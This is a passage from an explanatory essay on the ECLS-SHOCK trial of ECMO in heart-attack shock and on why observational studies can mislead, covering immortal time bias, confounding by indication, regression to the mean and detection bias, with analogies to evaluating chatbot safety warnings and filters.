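The most widely discussed objection is that more than three-quarters of the patients had been through a cardiac arrest, and some had brain injuries that ECMO could not treat. If ECMO works only in patients whose brains are intact, a trial made up mostly of resuscitated patients could miss the benefit.

The trial's own data give this idea only slight support. Among resuscitated patients, 48.1% died in each group. Among those who had not had a cardiac arrest, 46.8% died with ECMO and 52.2% without it, but there were only 93 of these patients, and the difference amounts to two deaths. Resuscitated controls were also no more likely to die than other controls, and more than half of them survived, so as a group they were far from beyond help.

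Thevathasan, Zeymer and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Varying Resuscitation Proportions of Resuscitated Patients on VA-ECMO Outcomes*, asked what the trial would have found with a different proportion of resuscitated patients. They combined the results for resuscitated and non-resuscitated patients, varying the resuscitated share from 0% to 100%. They also simulated a thousand trials of 420 patients at each proportion by resampling the real patients. With few resuscitated patients, the odds ratio for death fell to between 0.7 and 0.8, which would be a worthwhile benefit, but the intervals always included 1. They conclude that resuscitation alone is unlikely to explain the neutral result.

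This reply is less decisive than it sounds. An artificial trial without any resuscitated patients contains 420 entries, all copied from the same 93 people. Copying patients narrows the interval without adding information, so the result from the real subgroup, an odds ratio of 0.81 with an interval from 0.36 to 1.82, better reflects the uncertainty. Thevathasan and colleagues say that their analysis could have missed a real effect. Aurigemma and colleagues also describe a pooled analysis of trials of several devices, which found that any benefit was limited to patients with one type of heart attack and no risk of brain damage from lack of oxygen. There is no good evidence for the objection, but the trial is too small to rule it out.

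Other critics think some patients were not sick enough. De Backer and colleagues point out that a quarter of those on ECMO had a systolic pressure above 120 mm Hg when they entered the trial, and that the protocol did not require doctors to measure how much blood the heart was pumping. Lactate takes time to fall, so a high level may have lingered in patients who were already responding to treatment.

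If they are right, ECMO should have done better in the sicker patients, and it did, slightly. Among patients with lactate above 6 mmol per litre, 57.5% died with ECMO and 62.5% without. At lower levels, 34.5% died with ECMO and 28.2% without. A difference this large between subgroups would arise by chance about one time in four, and Thiele and colleagues found no convincing difference in any subgroup. But it would be reasonable to examine this pattern in the next trial.

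von Lewinski, Herold and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes of ECLS-SHOCK Eligibility Criteria Applied to a Real-World Cohort*, applied ECLS-SHOCK's entry criteria to 557 people with cardiogenic shock at a hospital in Graz, Austria. Only 148, or 27%, would have qualified. That figure exaggerates how unrepresentative the trial's patients were, because the 557 included people whose shock had nothing to do with a heart attack. Of the 385 whose shock did follow a heart attack, 38% would have qualified.

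Most of the others did not qualify because their lactate was too low, and they tended to be less severely ill. The trial therefore left out many of the patients who needed ECMO least. These patients face the same risk of bleeding, so there is little reason to expect better results in them. The Graz data are more worrying for groups such as people over 80, whom the trial excluded, and women, who made up 28% of the eligible patients in Graz but only 19% of the trial. About 57% of eligible patients in Graz died within 30 days, a higher rate than in the trial, so even hospitals that apply the same criteria may see a different population.

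### Early routine use and rescue

ECLS-SHOCK ruled out the benefit it was designed to detect, at least for a policy of giving ECMO immediately to all such patients, but it did not rule out a smaller one. A 5-percentage-point fall in mortality would save one patient in 20, and many doctors and patients would accept a higher risk of bleeding for that. A trial would need roughly 3,100 patients to detect that fall with the same reliability, and enrolling them at ECLS-SHOCK's rate would take about 25 years.

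The trial also did not test ECMO as a rescue treatment, used only when everything else is failing. Seven of the control patients who crossed over to ECMO had gone into a cardiac arrest that doctors could not reverse, and Thiele and colleagues considered ECMO reasonable in those cases because nothing else could restore the circulation. De Backer and colleagues accept that the evidence does not support systematic use of ECMO after a heart attack, but they consider it useful when the best medical treatment has failed. They worry that insurers, regulators or lawyers will read the trials as a reason to forbid it.

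Their concern is fair, but the claim that rescue ECMO works rests on clinical judgement and uncontrolled experience, as the case for early ECMO did before 2023. They add that trials will struggle to show ECMO's benefit because doctors will keep using it as a last resort. Taken too far, that argument would rule out any test of the treatment. Yet researchers have randomised patients in the most extreme case, where doctors start ECMO during a cardiac arrest that does not respond to ordinary resuscitation. Aurigemma and colleagues describe two such trials. ARREST, at a single hospital, stopped early because more patients survived with ECMO, while INCEPTION, at several hospitals, found no significant difference in survival with good brain function. Rescue ECMO can therefore be tested, and so far its benefit seems to depend on how quickly a team can act and which patients it selects.

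### Guidelines and practice since 2023

ECLS-SHOCK contradicted the expectation of benefit that had driven the spread of ECMO, and the rough agreement among doctors that early support was worth trying. It is often called a reversal, but it did not overturn a well-established finding, because the better observational studies had already found little or no benefit.

The 2025 American guideline on heart attacks and related emergencies moved routine ECMO from a weak recommendation to Class 3, the category for treatments it advises against. European guidelines, which date from 2023, still say that doctors may consider ECMO in severe shock if they start it early and plan to relieve the left ventricle. Both guidelines reserve ECMO for selected patients in experienced hospitals, so their advice differs less than their ratings suggest.

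In *Cardiogenic Shock and Mechanical Circulatory Support*, a review of developments in 2025, the ACC says that use of ECMO continues to grow although no randomised trial has shown that it lowers mortality. Doctors may be ignoring the evidence, or they may be using ECMO more for shock that was not caused by a heart attack. ECLS-SHOCK did not cover those cases, and heart attacks accounted for only about 20% of cardiogenic shock in a survey that De Backer and colleagues cite. Doctors may also have given up early routine ECMO while using it more often for rescue. Data on total use cannot separate these explanations, but they do show that a negative trial of one use of a device need not reduce its use overall.

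### The trials still to report

Two trials address the main gaps, but neither had reported when the ACC published its review. UNLOAD ECMO compares ECMO plus an Impella with ECMO alone to test whether relieving the left ventricle saves lives. A January 2026 copy of its registration, TrialX's *Left Ventricular Unloading to Improve Outcome in Cardiogenic Shock Patients on VA-ECMO*, lists it as no longer recruiting, and the ACC expected results soon. The investigators planned for 198 patients, a number they based on registry data that had linked unloading to lower mortality. If the registry exaggerated the benefit, the trial will be too small. With 99 patients in each group and about half of them dying, it can reliably detect a difference in mortality only if that difference is about 20 percentage points or more.

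ANCHOR tests ECMO combined with a balloon pump against standard treatment in 400 patients. The combination had looked promising in matched cohorts. In the trial's official record, *Assessment of ECMO in Acute Myocardial Infarction Cardiogenic Shock (ANCHOR)* (2019), the investigators say they expect an important benefit, and cite case series and large retrospective studies as grounds. By April 2024 the trial was on hold because of a fault in the equipment for inserting the balloon. Tundra Space's *Assessment of ECMO in Acute Myocardial Infarction Cardiogenic Shock*, a later copy of the record, shows that the trial had resumed by January 2025 and gives a completion date of October 2027.

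ANCHOR counts crossover to ECMO as a treatment failure. In the ECMO group, treatment fails if the patient dies within 30 days. In the control group, it also fails if the patient receives rescue ECMO. This stops rescue from hiding a benefit of early ECMO, but it can also make a benefit appear where there is none. If 13 of the 26 controls who went on to ECMO in ECLS-SHOCK survived, the same rule would have given a failure rate of 55% in the control group, against 48% with early ECMO. Early ECMO would have looked 7 percentage points better even though it saved almost nobody. Doctors in ANCHOR know which group a patient is in and decide who gets rescued, so a doctor who believes in ECMO could bias the main result without meaning to. The result to look at will therefore be deaths from any cause, which ANCHOR records as a secondary outcome.

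## How an uncontrolled comparison can show a benefit that does not exist

A comparison of death rates with and without ECMO mixes two quantities. One is the effect of ECMO on the patients who received it. The other is the gap that would have separated the two groups even if nobody had received it, because they were different patients to begin with. Angrist and Pischke, in *The Experimental Ideal*, write the relationship as a sum:

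observed difference = effect on the treated + baseline difference

Selection bias is the baseline difference between treated and untreated patients. A study measures only the sum of this difference and the treatment's effect. If the death rate is 10 percentage points lower with treatment, the treatment may have saved all those lives, or it may have had no effect, and the treated patients would have had the lower death rate anyway. Without randomisation, even a small baseline difference can make a useless treatment appear to save lives.

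### Dying too early to be treated

Imagine that 1,000 patients arrive at hospital in cardiogenic shock, and 100 die in the first hours, before a team can start treatment. Of the other 900, 400 die later whether or not they are treated, because the treatment has no effect. Doctors treat 300 of the 900, and we assume for now that they choose these patients at random.

Of the 300 treated patients, 133 die, or about 44%, the same rate as among all 900. An analyst then sorts the hospital records by treatment and puts the other 700 patients in the untreated group. That group includes the 100 early deaths, because those patients died before they could be treated. Another 267 untreated patients die later, so the group has 367 deaths out of 700, or about 52%. The treatment seems to have cut mortality by 8 percentage points.

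Immortal time bias can make a treatment appear to prolong survival when it does not. The "immortal" time is the wait for treatment, during which nobody in the treated group can die, because patients who die waiting are counted as untreated. *The influence of immortal time bias in observational studies* traces the idea to the early 1970s, when two studies reported that patients who received heart transplants outlived those who did not. The statistician Mitchell Gail noted that the recipients had to survive until their operation.

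The wait before treatment can simply be the time a patient takes to collect a prescription. *Randomized Trials Built on Sand* describes a Canadian study of 22,620 older people who had left hospital after treatment for chronic lung disease. The researchers followed everyone from the day of discharge and classed people as users if they collected an inhaled steroid within 90 days, so anyone who died in the first week without collecting one counted as a non-user. The study found a 29% lower death rate among users.

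Researchers still make this mistake often. *Identifying and avoiding design related biases in observational studies* (Hansford, Islam and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of 200 observational drug studies, more than three-quarters of which had at least one avoidable bias of this general kind. It also describes researchers who analysed a chemotherapy for ovarian cancer in different ways. An analysis with immortal time gave a hazard ratio of 0.56, suggesting that the drug nearly halved the death rate. When the researchers copied the design of a randomised trial, the ratio was 1.12, with an interval that included no effect (0.96 to 1.28).

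An analyst can easily correct the comparison in the invented example by leaving out the early deaths and comparing the treated patients with the 600 others who were alive when treatment became possible. Real patients start treatment at different times, so no single starting point works for all of them. Dropping the waiting time from the treated patients' follow-up is not enough either, because the untreated group still includes the early deaths.

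Early events can also bias a study against a treatment. Soumagnac, Fanet and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling time-related biases in ECPR observational studies*, discuss ECMO started during resuscitation. In three trials, teams took between 12 and 20 minutes to set it up. Patients who die during the wait count against ordinary resuscitation. But patients whose hearts restart within a few minutes never need ECMO and count in favour of ordinary resuscitation. Soumagnac and colleagues think that statistical adjustment cannot fully correct for this, partly because few comparable patients are still receiving ordinary resuscitation by the time ECMO starts.

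The same can happen with a chatbot. Suppose a company shows a safety warning only in conversations that reach ten turns, and its software closes any conversation in which the user asks for something dangerous. Of 1,000 conversations on a risky subject, 600 end before the tenth turn, 50 of them because the software closed them. Of the 400 that continue, the software closes 20. The closure rate is then 5% with the warning and 8.3% without it, so the warning appears to help even if no user reads it. If the software had closed only 10 of the short conversations, the rate without the warning would have been 1.7%, and the warning would have appeared to do harm.

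Suppose the company switches the warning on for a random half of users. An analyst who then compares conversations in which the warning appeared with those in which it did not will reintroduce the bias. *What Is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* (Fresh and Shin, 2026) points out that a user and an AI produce a conversation jointly. What appears partway through therefore depends partly on who the user is.

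### Treating the patients most likely to survive

Doctors use their judgement to choose whom to treat, and they may withhold an invasive treatment from a patient who seems too sick to save. This is one form of confounding by indication. Suppose that the 900 patients who survive the first hours include 450 healthier patients, of whom 30% die, and 450 sicker ones, of whom 58.9% die. The total is still 400 deaths. The doctors treat 200 of the healthier patients and 100 of the sicker ones, and the treatment still has no effect.

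About 119 of the 300 treated patients now die, or 39.6%. Among the 700 untreated patients there are 381 deaths, including the 100 early ones, or 54.4%. The false benefit has grown to 14.8 points. Immortal time and selection each contribute about half of it:

| How doctors choose | Early deaths | Deaths, treated | Deaths, untreated | False benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By lot | Left out | 44.4% | 44.4% | None |
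| By lot | Counted | 44.4% | 52.4% | 8 points |
| Healthier patients favoured | Left out | 39.6% | 46.9% | 7 points |
| Healthier patients favoured | Counted | 39.6% | 54.4% | 15 points |

In this example, bias alone produces an effect as large as the 14-point benefit that ECLS-SHOCK was designed to detect. The example is invented and does not measure the bias in any actual ECMO cohort, but its assumptions are not unusual. One patient in ten dies early, and doctors treat healthier patients twice as often as sicker ones.

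With 10,000 such patients, the confidence interval would run from about 13 to 17 points, although the true effect is zero.

A company would have the same problem if it offered an optional safe mode and compared the users who switched it on with those who didn't. Cautious people are more likely to switch it on and less likely to use the software in risky ways. Software logs are detailed, but they leave out a lot about the users. In *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), platform practitioners broadly expected confounding when they used short-term behaviour to predict long-term outcomes, partly because very active users may differ from others in something as simple as free time.

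### Treating the sickest patients

Selection can also hide a real benefit. Angrist and Pischke use a 2005 American survey in which people rated their health from 1 (excellent) to 5 (poor). Those who had spent a night in hospital during the past year averaged 2.79, and everyone else averaged 2.07. The hospital group probably reported worse health because ill people are more likely to go to hospital, not because hospitals made them ill.

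To see how far this can go, give the 900 patients a treatment that works, one that saves a tenth of those who would otherwise have died. This time doctors keep it for the desperate cases and treat 250 of the sicker patients but only 50 of the healthier ones. Without treatment, 54.1% of these 300 people would have died; with it, 48.7% do. But only 39.6% of the 600 untreated patients die, because most of them were healthier from the start. In the form of the sum above, with positive numbers meaning more deaths among the treated:

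+9.0 = −5.4 + 14.4

A treatment that lowers mortality by 5.4 percentage points appears to raise it by 9. If the analyst also counts the 100 early deaths, mortality in the untreated group rises to 48.3%, and the treatment appears to have no effect. So a study that finds no difference can still be biased.

An AI company would get a similar result if it sent human reviewers into the most alarming conversations and then compared the outcomes of those conversations with the outcomes of the rest. The reviewed conversations would probably end worse, however good the reviewers were.

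### Why matching fixes only what somebody recorded

The earlier example, leaving aside the early deaths, was a useless treatment that doctors gave mostly to healthier patients. If the hospitals had recorded whether each patient was in the healthier or sicker half, an analyst could compare treated and untreated patients within each half. The false benefit would disappear, because 30% of the healthier patients and 58.9% of the sicker ones die with or without treatment. If the hospitals didn't record this, the analyst could match patients on age and sex, but that helps only to the extent that age and sex correlate with how sick the patients were.

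Most hospital records fall somewhere in between. Suppose a severity score puts four out of five patients in the correct half, and the analyst pairs each treated patient with an untreated one who has the same score. Mortality is then 39.6% in the treated group and 44.3% in the matched group. Matching shrinks the false benefit from about 7 percentage points to about 5, which removes only a third of the bias even though the two groups look perfectly balanced on the score.

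*Outcomes in Cardiogenic Shock Patients with Extracorporeal Membrane Oxygenation Use* shows how badly matching can fail. The study matched patients on age, sex, income, insurance and season, yet 48.9% died with ECMO and 4.0% without it. A 4% death rate is far too low for cardiogenic shock. The diagnosis codes used in the study covered about one in eight of all emergency department visits, so most of the comparison patients were probably not in shock.

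Analysts can at least work out how strong an unrecorded factor would have to be to explain a result away. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) gives the formula for one such measure, the E-value, where RR is a risk ratio above 1:

E-value = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

In the invented data, before matching and without the early deaths, untreated patients die 1.18 times as often as treated ones, which gives an E-value of about 1.6. A hidden factor could explain the whole gap if it were 1.6 times as common among the untreated and made death 1.6 times as likely. Severity exceeds both thresholds, since sicker patients make up 58% of the untreated group and 33% of the treated group, and they die about twice as often as healthier ones. An analyst who knew only the E-value would still have to judge whether such a factor was plausible.

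Software data often omit what a person was in the middle of doing. In *Event-Time Confounding Under Bursty Human Dynamics*, Iannelli (2026) examined whether answers from AI chatbots lead people to search the web more. Iannelli picked out busy moments in people's browsing when no chatbot answer had arrived and ran the usual analysis as if one had. This reproduced 76% of the apparent effect. Comparing people with others who had been similarly active over the previous 30 days barely lowered that figure, to 75%, because someone planning a holiday searches a lot that afternoon, whatever they did last month.

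Comparing with moments of similar recent activity cut the apparent effect from 2.87 extra searches an hour to 0.79. Iannelli could not confirm that even this smaller figure was unbiased. In simulations where the true effect was zero, matching on recent activity could still produce an apparent effect, and the usual checks often failed to reveal the problem.

### Acting when things are at their worst

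Before-and-after comparisons avoid some of these problems because they compare the same people or the same product, but they have others. Suppose a chatbot company receives about 100 complaints a week about dangerous answers, and the number varies randomly between roughly 70 and 130. One week there are 130, the managers are alarmed, and engineers add a filter. Even if the filter does nothing, the best guess for the following week is 100 complaints, a fall of 23%.

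This is regression to the mean. An extreme figure usually reflects some bad luck as well as the underlying rate, and the bad luck is unlikely to recur. Linden (2013), in *Assessing regression to the mean effects in health care initiatives*, writes that people rarely mention it when discussing health programmes, although many programmes select patients because their figures are extreme.

A programme in Camden, New Jersey, shows how large the effect can be. Nurses, social workers and health workers visited patients who were frequently admitted to hospital, and helped them to get care and benefits. The programme became nationally known and spread to other cities, although the evidence for it was a before-and-after analysis of 36 patients and a matched study of 149. *Health Care Hotspotting* (Finkelstein, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) reports a later trial that randomly assigned 800 patients to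 the programme or to usual care. Between the six months before enrolment and the six months after, hospital admissions fell by 38 percentage points in the programme group and by a similar amount in the control group. Within 180 days, 62.3% of the programme group and 61.7% of the control group had been readmitted.

Finkelstein told MIT News that health interventions happen "almost by definition" at a time of unusually poor health or high cost. Companies likewise add many AI safeguards when problems are unusually common, since they have little reason to add one otherwise.

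### Improvements already under way

Before-and-after comparisons also mislead when the underlying rate was already falling, as with the chatbot whose bad replies grew rarer all summer. A change in who uses the product can cause such a fall. If a chatbot company signs up more office customers every month, and few people ask for anything dangerous at work, dangerous requests will fall as a share of all conversations with or without a new filter.

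Trends like this are especially likely when a problem is in the news. Chen, Hemming and colleagues (2015), in *Secular trends and evaluation of complex interventions*, use the term "rising tide" for cases where organisations test a new measure when people are already worried about the problem and trying to fix it. One of their examples is a programme that a Boston hospital began in 1993 to shorten stays after surgery. Stays became shorter, but they also fell at neighbouring hospitals without the programme, and both declines had begun before the programme started. Across the United States, the average stay fell from 9.1 days in 1990 to 7.8 in 1995.

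A rising tide can also hide the benefit of a measure that works. If the comparison hospitals are adopting similar measures, the study compares one version of the improvement with another and may find no difference. Chen and colleagues therefore warn against assuming that a measure that added nothing in such a period would add nothing elsewhere.

### Outcomes that depend on who is looking

All the examples so far assume that the records count outcomes correctly. Núñez and Matthews (2025), in *Detection bias and the role of negative control outcomes*, distinguish the true outcome from the recorded one, which also depends on how carefully anyone looks for it. They discuss a study in which people who started taking statins, drugs that lower cholesterol, were diagnosed with diabetes more often than people who did not. Patients on a new drug may see their doctors more often, which gives them more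 chances to be diagnosed with diabetes they already had.

Núñez and Matthews make an exception for death from any cause, which is very hard to miss in either group. ECLS-SHOCK used that outcome, so its main result does not have this weakness. Harm from AI is much easier to miss. According to *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, public databases of AI incidents mostly capture events that attract attention.

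Suppose users send a chatbot 1,000 harmful requests a week, and the company's detection software flags 600 of them. The company adds a warning that such requests may lead to a ban. Users send just as many, but they word them more carefully, and the software now flags only 450. The company's figures show a 25% fall in harmful requests, although the true number has not changed. If the company had instead improved the software to flag 800 of the 1,000, its figures would have shown a rise of a third.

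Randomisation does not solve this problem. Núñez and Matthews describe a trial that randomly assigned people to wear surgical masks in public and asked them about symptoms after 14 days. Mask wearers may have felt protected and been slower to attribute a vague symptom to an infection. The benefit was largest among people who had believed in masks from the start. An A/B test of the chatbot warning would mislead in the same way. Flagged requests would fall by 25% among users who saw the warning and stay level among the rest, although both groups sent the same number.

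## How often observational studies and randomised trials disagree

The better observational studies of ECMO came close to the result of ECLS-SHOCK. Two other treatments for cardiogenic shock have also been tested in both kinds of study. Observational studies made one of them look much worse than it was.

### A heart pump that looked harmful

The Impella is a small pump on the end of a catheter. A doctor threads it through an artery until it sits across the aortic valve, where it draws blood out of the left ventricle and releases it into the aorta. The pump moves blood in the same direction as the heart does, so it reduces the ventricle's work.

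Large American cohorts nevertheless linked the Impella with more deaths. One study used two national heart registries covering 28,304 patients in cardiogenic shock whose doctors reopened an artery between 2015 and 2017. The researchers paired 1,680 patients on an Impella with 1,680 on a balloon pump, matching them on factors including medical history, coronary anatomy and laboratory results. In hospital, 45.0% of the Impella patients died, compared with 34.1% of those on a balloon pump, a difference of 10.9 percentage points (confidence interval 7.6 to 14.2).

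*Comparative Effectiveness of Percutaneous Microaxial Left Ventricular Assist Device* (Almarzooq, Song and colleagues, 2023) analysed insurance claims for 23,478 older Americans in four ways. After patients were reweighted to make the groups similar, 30-day mortality was 14.9 percentage points higher with the Impella. An analysis that allowed two days for treatment to start gave a similar result. The third analysis used an instrumental variable, which is something that affects which treatment people get but has no other link to the outcome. The variable was how often each hospital used the pump, which differs widely between hospitals. If equally sick patients arrive at hospitals with high and low use, comparing the hospitals is a little like randomising. This analysis put mortality 13.5 points higher with the Impella (interval 3.9 to 23.2). The fourth, based on how hospitals' use of the pump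 changed over time, was too imprecise to be very informative.

Although their methods agreed, Almarzooq and colleagues suspected that several had failed for related reasons, and they wanted randomised trials. The patients who got the pump had more signs of severe illness, the claims data lacked direct measures of severity, and hospitals that used the pump a lot had different patients from those that didn't.

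The DanGer Shock trial then found the opposite. *Microaxial Flow Pump or Standard Care in Infarct-Related Cardiogenic Shock* (Møller, Engstrøm and colleagues, 2024) reports on 355 patients randomly assigned to an Impella plus standard care or to standard care alone. After 180 days, 45.8% of the Impella group and 58.5% of the control group had died, a difference of 12.7 percentage points. The hazard ratio was 0.74 (confidence interval 0.55 to 0.99), so based on these figures alone, the true benefit could have been very small. The longer follow-up makes that less likely. According to the ACC, 52.5% of the Impella group and 68.8% of the control group had died after ten years (hazard ratio 0.70, confidence interval 0.54 to 0.92), and Impella patients had lived about 600 days longer on average.

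The pump also did harm. Severe bleeding, a leg starved of blood or another serious device complication occurred in 24.0% of the Impella group and 6.2% of the control group. In the Impella group, 41.9% needed dialysis or similar kidney support, compared with 26.7% of the control group. The trial contradicted the cohorts' findings on deaths, although it confirmed that they were right about bleeding.

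DanGer Shock found 12.7 percentage points fewer deaths with the pump, while the observational estimates were 11 to 15 points more, a gap of about 24 to 28 points. Differences between the patients may explain some of this gap. The trial excluded people still in a deep coma after a cardiac arrest outside hospital (American College of Cardiology, *Microaxial Flow Pump in Infarct-Related Cardiogenic Shock*, 2024). Only 20% of its patients had been resuscitated, while 43% of those in the registry study had had a cardiac arrest. Trial doctors also put the pump in early, typically 15 minutes after randomisation. Aurigemma and colleagues cite a registry in which only 24.4% of patients would have qualified for the trial.

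The pump might save lives in patients like those in the trial and kill others, but the simpler explanation is that doctors gave the stronger pump to sicker patients and the records did not show how sick they were. The first explanation requires a harm so large that it is hard to believe. If the pump lowers mortality by 12.7 points in a quarter of patients, it would have to raise mortality by about 19 points in the other three-quarters to produce the 10.9-point increase in the registry study. A small earlier trial, IMPRESS, provides limited evidence about those other patients, because 92% of its 48 participants had had a cardiac arrest outside hospital. About 46% died within 30 days with the Impella and 50% without it, which is no sign of a large harm, although 48 patients are too few to exclude one.

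Anyone who had acted on the cohort studies would have given up a pump that saves about one in eight patients like those in DanGer Shock. But that trial does not show that the pump helps all heart patients. The American College of Cardiology's *No Benefit for Left-Ventricular Unloading in Patients with Severe LV Dysfunction* (2026) describes a trial of a miniature heart pump used during procedures to widen narrowed arteries in people with heart failure. The pump had no significant overall benefit, and after two years patients who received it were almost twice as likely to have died of a cardiovascular cause as those who did not.

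### Relieving the left ventricle during ECMO

Doctors also use the Impella to unload the ventricle during ECMO, and the observational evidence for this use was favourable. *Left Ventricular Unloading Is Associated With Lower Mortality* (Schrage, Becher and colleagues, 2020) used records of 686 ECMO patients from 16 hospitals in four countries. It matched 255 patients who had both devices with 255 who had ECMO alone, on age, sex, blood pressure, lactate, blood acidity and several other characteristics. Within 30 days, 58.3% of the patients with both devices and 65.7% of those with ECMO alone had died (hazard ratio 0.79, confidence interval 0.63 to 0.98). Severe bleeding was about twice as common in the group with both devices (38.4% against 17.9%).

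This study is fairly careful and includes lactate readings, which insurance claims lack, but it has at least two weaknesses. The patients on ECMO alone were treated between 2005 and 2019, while those with both devices were treated from 2013 onwards, so any improvement in intensive care over that time would favour the group with both devices. Some patients also received the Impella after ECMO had started and had to survive long enough to get it, which introduces immortal time bias. Schrage and colleagues partly dealt with this by separately analysing patients who received the Impella before ECMO or within two hours of it. The hazard ratio for these patients was 0.76, so immortal time probably does not account for most of the result.

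A later cohort study, *Timing of active left ventricular unloading*, compared early with delayed unloading and found an even larger advantage for starting early, with a hazard ratio of 0.64 (0.46 to 0.88).

The randomised EARLY-UNLOAD trial found no such advantage. Doctors at a South Korean hospital assigned 116 patients on ECMO to unloading within 12 hours or to a conventional approach, in which they unloaded the ventricle only if it showed clear signs of strain. After 30 days, 46.6% of the early group and 44.8% of the conventional group had died. Fluid cleared from the lungs in a median of 3 days with early unloading and 5 days with the conventional approach, so a surrogate outcome again improved without any visible effect on survival.

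The trial is too small to count as a second failure of observational research. Its hazard ratio was 1.02, with an interval from 0.59 to 1.74, which includes both 0.79 and 0.64. Half of the conventional group also ended up having the ventricle unloaded. Instead of using an Impella, the doctors drained the left side of the heart with a tube passed through the wall between the upper chambers, which may work less well or better. The cohorts and the trial could therefore both be right. The UNLOAD ECMO trial, which does use an Impella, should give a more direct answer.

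### Averages across hundreds of treatments

Three treatments for one condition are too few to show how often observational studies and randomised trials disagree, so researchers have compared the two across large numbers of medical questions. The usual measure is a ratio of ratios, the relative effect in the trials divided by the relative effect in the observational studies. A value of 1 means the two effects are the same. If trials of a drug give a relative risk of 0.81 and observational studies give 0.75, the ratio of ratios is 1.08.

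*Healthcare outcomes assessed with observational study designs* (Toews, Anglemyer and colleagues, 2024) is the latest review of this kind from Cochrane, an organisation that summarises medical evidence. It combined 34 earlier reviews and found a ratio of ratios of 1.08 (interval 1.01 to 1.15). In 23 of the 34, the two kinds of study agreed on average. Toews and colleagues conclude, with low certainty, that there is little or no difference between the two kinds of study in their results. Many of the 34 reviews had weaknesses, and their results varied more than chance would explain.

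An average ratio close to 1, such as that 1.08, can mean that most observational studies are right or that their errors cancel. If one study overestimates the relative risk by 50% and another underestimates it by a third, the ratios are 0.67 and 1.5. These average to 1 on the usual logarithmic scale, even though both studies are badly wrong. Someone deciding about a single treatment needs to know the spread of the errors as well as the average.

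*Treatment Effects in Randomized and Nonrandomized Studies of Pharmacological Interventions* (Salcher-Konrad, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) measured how much the results of randomised trials and non-randomised studies of drugs differ. It covered 346 questions for which an earlier analysis had pooled both kinds of study, 2,746 studies in all. There was no clear bias on average. The non-randomised results were more favourable for 54% of the questions and the trial results for 46%.

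Agreement was worse on individual questions. The two kinds of study reached different statistical conclusions about 37.6% of the drugs, meaning that one kind found a clear effect in a particular direction and the other did not. Most often, for 19.9% of the drugs, the non-randomised studies found a clear benefit and the trials were inconclusive. For another 9.5%, it was the other way round. Only four drugs showed a clear benefit in one kind of study and a clear harm in the other.

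The 37.6% figure overstates the disagreement, because a small trial can miss a benefit that a larger study detects even if neither is biased. The trials here were often tiny, with a median of 100 participants. Salcher-Konrad and colleagues also found that the two estimates differed by more than chance would readily explain on 15.6% of questions, compared with about 5% expected from chance alone. The true share is probably higher than 15.6%, since small studies have wide confidence intervals that can hide a real difference.

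Salcher-Konrad and colleagues also estimated how much the discrepancy varies from one question to another after allowing for chance. If the discrepancies follow a bell curve on the logarithmic scale, then for a drug with a true odds ratio of 0.80 in trials, non-randomised studies would give an odds ratio between about 0.46 and 1.26 for 95% of questions. A modestly useful drug could therefore appear to more than halve the odds of a bad outcome, or to raise them by about a quarter.

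Research on diet shows a very similar spread. *Evaluating agreement between individual nutrition randomised controlled trials and cohort studies* compares 54 pairs of studies, each pair on the same question, and finds an average ratio of 1.00. But the expected range for a new pair is 0.64 to 1.56, and nine of the 54 pairs clearly disagreed. *Comparative effectiveness and safety of pharmaceuticals assessed in observational studies*, another review of drugs, also reports no average difference but substantial variation between studies.

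Researchers who already know a trial's result might steer their analysis towards it, perhaps without noticing, which would make observational studies look more reliable than they are. Salcher-Konrad and colleagues therefore looked separately at 146 questions for which a non-randomised study came out before the first trial. The estimates differed beyond chance for 21.2% of these questions, and the conclusions differed for 34.2%. These results are about as mixed as the overall results, and they are more relevant to anyone who has to decide before a trial exists.

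Some of the non-randomised studies were experiments in which the investigators controlled who received the drug but did not assign it by chance, perhaps by letting doctors or patients choose. These experiments exaggerated the benefit by 19% on average, while purely observational studies showed no average bias. A company that tests a safeguard on customers it picked is running this kind of experiment, and planning it does not make the comparison fair.

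### Copying trials in insurance records

Most observational studies are not designed to reproduce a particular trial, so some disagreements may arise because the two studies addressed different questions. The RCT-DUPLICATE project tried to avoid this problem. In *Emulation of Randomized Clinical Trials With Nonrandomized Database Analyses*, Wang, Schneeweiss and colleagues (2023) imitated 32 drug trials using American insurance claims, copying each trial's entry criteria, treatments and outcomes as closely as the data allowed.

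Even then, by Salcher-Konrad and colleagues' account, only 56% of the imitations reached the same conclusion as the trial, and the results disagreed in about a quarter of cases. But the failures were not spread evenly. Wang and colleagues divided the trials into 16 that the claims data could imitate closely and 16 that they could not, for example because patients had started the drug in hospital, where claims record little about individual drugs. The correlation between the effects in the trials and in the imitations was 0.93 in the first group and 0.53 in the second. (A correlation of 1 would mean that the two sets of results rise and fall together perfectly.)

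This is the most encouraging evidence for observational research, but it has limits. The researchers made the division after the results were in, so hindsight may have influenced it. They had also chosen trials that looked feasible to imitate, and most of the 32 trials tested drugs for common long-term illnesses. A doctor choosing between two similar diabetes pills often has no strong reason to prefer one for a patient who is about to get worse, whereas the patient's likely decline is a main consideration when a doctor decides whether to put a dying patient on a pump.

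### Facebook's advertising experiments

Records from software platforms resemble AI deployment data more closely than insurance claims do, but observational estimates from these records agree much less closely with randomised experiments. Facebook lets advertisers run experiments with a holdout group that never sees the advertisement.

The same records allow an observational study. Many people in the group eligible for the advertisement never see it, because they don't log on that week or because another advertiser outbids the first. An analyst can ignore the holdout group and compare the people who saw the advertisement with those who didn't, which is roughly what a company without an experiment would have to do. The two groups differ from the start, since heavy users see more advertisements and may also shop more online, and Facebook's software is designed to show each advertisement to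 people likely to respond.

In *A Comparison of Approaches to Advertising Measurement* (2019), Gordon, Zettelmeyer and colleagues compared observational estimates with randomised trial results for 15 American advertising campaigns, using about 500 million observations. For the observational estimates, they used matching, regression and weighting to adjust for differences in users' characteristics and behaviour. In half of the campaigns, every method misjudged the increase in purchases by a factor of three or more.

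Perhaps the researchers simply needed better data. Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2023) tested that in *Close Enough?*, with 663 experiments and more than 5,000 recorded features of each user. They compared two methods. The first grouped users by their propensity score and, within each group, compared those who saw the advertisement with those who didn't. The second, double machine learning, trains one model to predict who will see the advertisement and another to predict who will act anyway, then uses both to correct the comparison. The median increases caused by the advertisements came out as follows:

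| Outcome | Randomised experiment | Double machine learning | Propensity score groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early step, such as viewing a page | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Intermediate step | 18% | 58% | 176% |
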